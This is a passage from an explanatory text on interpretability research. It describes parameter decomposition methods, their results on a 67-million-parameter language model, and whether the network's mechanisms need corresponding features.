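where $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $e_i$ is the axis for its output. If only the first feature is active, the second and third parts produce negative readings, which ReLU turns into zero. We could therefore delete these two parts, or shrink them by any amount, and the output would be the same. On this input, the network uses only the first part. There are three parts although the matrix has only two columns and a rank of 2, so the method can handle superposition.

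*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then keeps the $k$ components with the largest contributions and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. To keep the components simple, it also penalises the total rank of the active ones,

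$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is component $c$'s share of weight matrix $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is active on the input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Without some such penalty, the whole network could count as a single component.

The method needs a lot of memory because each component takes up as much as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that it is also sensitive to its settings. Their replacement randomly weakens parts to test which ones matter. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately, though the models were only slightly larger than before. Parameter decomposition has worked on toy mechanisms that are in superposition, take up several dimensions or don't line up with neurons, heads or layers. These are useful checks because researchers know the right answer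 in advance, which they don't for real networks.

### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_cV_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each *subcomponent* $U_cV_c^\top$ reads the activation along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. Unlike the error nodes in attribution graphs, it is the same for every input, and the method treats it as something the network should never need.

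A separate network estimates each subcomponent's importance $g_c$ for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the estimates, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ therefore stays at full strength, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength from 0 to 1, in any combination with the others.

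Testing combinations matters because two subcomponents may cancel. Suppose one adds 3 to the log-odds of a word and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the prediction, so the method, called *adversarial parameter decomposition*, counts both as important. The researchers can't try every combination, so they try random ones and use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

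They also had to discourage subcomponents from doing two jobs. In some of their decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to serve one purpose when its reading was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. They discouraged frequent use with an extra penalty, which is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens in a batch. For $n = 8$ this expression is about 25.4, while for two subcomponents that are fully important on four tokens each it totals only 18.6, so separating the two jobs lowers the penalty.

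The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Together, without the remainder, the subcomponents gave a prediction loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. The selected subcomponents therefore capture much of what the model does but leave out a good deal.

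The more demanding test gave a worse result. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the model's text still made some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but some combinations of these subcomponents clearly matter.

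The decomposition did better on feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to replace general latents with narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, and each time the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). In transcoders, the number of active latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A narrow duplicate is less useful in parameter decomposition because the tests can switch it back on where it isn't supposed to matter, which distorts the output. The steady number removes one sign that the subcomponents were artifacts of the method, though it doesn't prove that each run found the same ones.

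The decomposition also matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods on the same objective, although transcoders then did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on. Many subcomponents were easy to interpret. One responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The researchers also edited the model's weights by hand and changed how it predicts emotions, which suggests they understood at least that part of the computation.

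### A mechanism without a feature

Parameter decomposition could find a mechanism that has no corresponding feature, because it selects parts by their effect on the output and doesn't require any activation to represent something. The best candidate so far is in the small model's second attention layer, where several heads attend mainly to recent tokens. A head compares one token's query with another token's key to determine how much the first attends to the second. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the attention to recent tokens to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, which interact most strongly when the tokens are close together. When they deleted query subcomponents one at a time, only deleting this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

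The two subcomponents matter at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions, so they hardly distinguish one text from another. The model regularly attends to recent tokens, and nothing in the experiments suggests that any state represents an instruction to do so. That looks like tacit knowledge in Dennett's sense, although a defender of the strong version could still say that the two subcomponents read atoms that are nearly always active.

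Each subcomponent in a parameter decomposition reads the activation with a dot product, $V_c \cdot h$, so $V_c$ can always be called a feature. But a matrix reads its input with dot products whatever format the input has. This is true even in the small recurrent networks that store lists in onion representations. The success of parameter decomposition is therefore not evidence that activations are sparse sums of atoms.

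The method may also miss more general tacit knowledge. Applied to the knight matrix, it would probably find 64 subcomponents, one for each starting square, because only one is needed at a time. Each would list the squares a knight could reach from that square, and someone would still have to compare the lists to notice the rule they share. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way of clustering subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely needed it for this model.

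A disposition such as bringing the queen out early in chess could be even harder to isolate, because it might result from many small preferences that also serve other purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs, and say that otherwise it couldn't be decomposed into separate functional units. If a network doesn't do this, a list of its mechanisms could be as incomplete as a list of its features.
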